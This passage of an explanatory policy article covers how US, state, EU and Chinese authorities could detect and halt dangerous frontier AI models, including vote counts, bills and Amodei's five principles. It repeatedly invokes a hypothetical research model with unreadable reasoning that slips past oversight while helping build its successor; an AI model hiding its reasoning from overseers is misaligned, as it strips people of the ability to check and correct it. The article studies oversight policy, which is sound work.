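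At the December meeting, for instance, officials repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat". That may be true, but it would be easier to check if a testing centre still published its work.

### What could Congress pass?

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by prolonging debate, and two thirds of both houses to override a president's veto. If every member votes and every Democrat agrees, that means:

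| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 of 173 |

Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, and names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have already pushed for action. Overriding a veto is much harder, because it would require either a quarter of Senate Republicans to defy a president of their own party or a bill so watered down that it hardly restrained anyone.

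Congress can partly work around the veto. It can attach money for CAISSI to the annual defence bill, which a president finds hard to reject, or refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI it dislikes. It can also make company staff testify under oath. Wiblin would ask which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training now, and whether any company has withheld a safety test result because it was so bad. A hearing can't halt a training run, but the answers could help outsiders notice a dangerous gain in capabilities.

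The bills under discussion range from disclosure requirements to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes by the start of December. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams (2026), it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

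The permanent ban would be hard to apply in time. To stop a superintelligent model from being built, rather than confiscate it afterward, a regulator would have to predict before training what the model could do, and Pachocki says even OpenAI finds this difficult. The temporary pause doesn't depend on a forecast for each model, but it would also stop a lot of harmless work.

A draft federal bill from October is among the weaker proposals. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI calls it the only federal bill Anthropic has supported. According to Common Dreams, the industry wrote the bill, which would override certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if the model threatened imminent catastrophic harm. The government almost certainly couldn't block the hypothetical research model with unreadable reasoning under that standard, because nobody could show that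 a catastrophe was imminent.

People disagree about whether the president could act without a new law. The AI Futures Project argued over the summer that the government could already make American companies slow down, with little preparation. A reader objected that no statute mentions training runs or limits on AI capabilities, that the Supreme Court has interpreted the president's emergency economic powers narrowly, and that a new law and its detailed regulations would take four to six years. The group's own model puts the automation of coding in June 2028, so the rules would arrive at least two years after that. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, and that the government had already pressured Anthropic and OpenAI without a specific law.

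The June order shows that a determined administration can find a legal tool, but export law is designed to control who gets a technology. Using it to stop an American company from training a model with American staff in a US data centre would stretch the law much further, and a court might well block it.

Wiblin expects only another shock, at least as big as the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, could change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override him. He wants people to draft good laws now, because after such a shock, legislators who know little about AI would be writing rules for a furious public. He predicts the slogan would be "ban superintelligence".

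### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei set out what he wants a federal law to contain. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, includes a useful summary of the first two points, and Common Dreams describes the rest:

1. **Risk assessments.** A developer would have to assess a new model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents publicly.
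2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, its internal use or its training if the risk was unacceptable, after following a set procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would have to admit them by law, with access like an employee's.
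4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
5. **Capability thresholds.** NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes these as checkpoints, at which a developer must show evidence of specific safety properties before going further, in contrast to an open-ended pause.

The power to block training and internal use is the most important item. Neither the June order nor the state laws that require summaries of internal risks gave officials that power. With it, they could stop the hypothetical research model before it began work on its successor, if the risk assessment mentioned the model's unreadable reasoning and someone at the agency understood why that mattered.

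Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. thezvi agrees with both points but doubts that the assessments and tests would constrain companies much. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate one for itself, so a company could file the required paperwork without letting it affect the real decision.

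### Capture, or too little control?

Sacks replied that the plan was a way to get rid of competitors through regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules meant to restrain it and uses them against its rivals. His main evidence is a draft bill that he says Anthropic wrote. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would count any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷, so the rules would cover a company that used about 1% as much computing. Sacks adds that a start-up that only adjusted someone else's model of that size would presumably have to follow all the rules too.

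This is a fair criticism of the threshold, and legislators could fix it without giving up on regulation. The EU also uses a threshold of 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose a systemic risk. But its guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as the model's developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Congress could copy that rule, or raise the threshold to 10²⁶.

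Sacks objects more broadly to requiring government approval at all. In August he compared a proposed federal testing body to the DMV and warned that China would win while models waited for approval. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) explains that he would rely on product liability instead. Europe's strict product liability rules start on 9 December. Liability should discipline a company whose agents break into a customer's computers, since the customer can sue. It is much weaker when a model hasn't harmed anyone yet, or when a disaster is so large that the company couldn't pay for the damage or, as in Miller's case, nobody is left alive to sue.

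Amodei's proposals would let officials halt Anthropic's own training and let states set stricter rules, which would be a strange way to capture the regulator. A company trying to do that would ask for rules that were expensive for small rivals but did little to constrain itself. The October draft fits that description much better. Bullock complains that Anthropic's lobbying conflicts with its essays, and the company's record this year gives him some support. In June it published a legislative framework that included the authority to block risky models and would override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reported. By October its lobbyists were promoting a bill that did far less. Amodei has now promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will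 keep opposing strong bills, and suggests testing this by writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

Sacks has interests too. He invests in technology companies and co-chairs the council that Trump has asked for a report on the risks of AI.

Other critics think the principles are too weak. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the waiting period to the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. Amodei's 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. On these figures, Amodei's wait would provide far less than the extra year or two he spoke of in September.

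Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar verdict on the 14 days. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level, so the 14-day waits would come to 84 days in total. Waits of 90 days would come to almost a year and a half, but only if research stopped completely during each one, which Gould and Bostock give good reason to doubt.

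Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably whether a model will be dangerous, so an agency that judges models one at a time could approve dangerous ones. A longer wait wouldn't solve this problem. The power to block a model is useful only if officials use it when the evidence is unclear. The law could put the burden of proof on the developer, who would then have to wait if the results were unclear. Amodei's thresholds seem to work this way, since the developer has to produce the evidence. But his second principle, as summarised, lets the government block an unacceptable risk, so officials might have to prove the danger.

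### Europe, the states and China

Other authorities have different powers:

| Authority | Can it find out? | Can it stop a model? | Has it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Partly, through voluntary testing and tips | Yes, by restricting access; its power over training is doubtful | Yes, access to two models for 18 days |
| California and New York | Partly, through summaries and incident reports | Only through the courts | Not so far |
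| Illinois | Better, if its audits are thorough | An audit can't halt a model by itself | No known case |
| European Union | Yes, for models on its market | Yes, it can restrict or recall them | No known case |
| China | Yes, for public services; probably for others if it asks | Yes | Services that broke its rules; no known case of a dangerous gain |

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. On paper, this is the clearest power to stop a model that any democratic authority has. The Commission doesn't appear to have used it on a leading model. The June order did take Fable 5 off the European market, but it came from a department in Washington that was concerned about foreigners.

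The European power works best on models sold in Europe. If an American developer kept a model for its own research, the Commission could ask questions and perhaps impose a fine, but ordering the model off the European market would change nothing. The company might even prefer to keep its best models in the United States, where it could use them without European testing.

Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of leading developers. An auditor could discover what the unchecked summaries in California and New York might leave out, such as the unreadable reasoning. Illinois would have no direct power to stop the danger, but it could warn others who had that power. States may become more active, since Democrats also won six more governorships in November and now hold 30.

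The Chinese government has shown that it can stop a company. In November 2020 it halted the share sale of the financial firm Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion. Regulators have acted against services that skipped these steps. But the rules mostly govern what a chatbot may say, and they exempt research and internal use that doesn't serve the public. A Chinese developer could therefore create a dangerous new capability without triggering the assessment. It is hard to judge from outside whether officials would then intervene, because they could do so without announcing it.

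Neither the United States nor China can easily stop the other's developers, so an agreement between them would remove the excuse that both use. After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the subject. Amodei welcomed these steps in his November essay. He also wants to keep controls on chip exports and has warned that any agreement with China must deal with secret cheating like the Soviet Union's violations of the treaty against biological weapons.

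The channel could help one government learn of a runaway model in the other's territory, if the other chose to report it. Neither government could use it to check whether the other had stopped training. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't let each other's inspectors into their missile bases until 1988.
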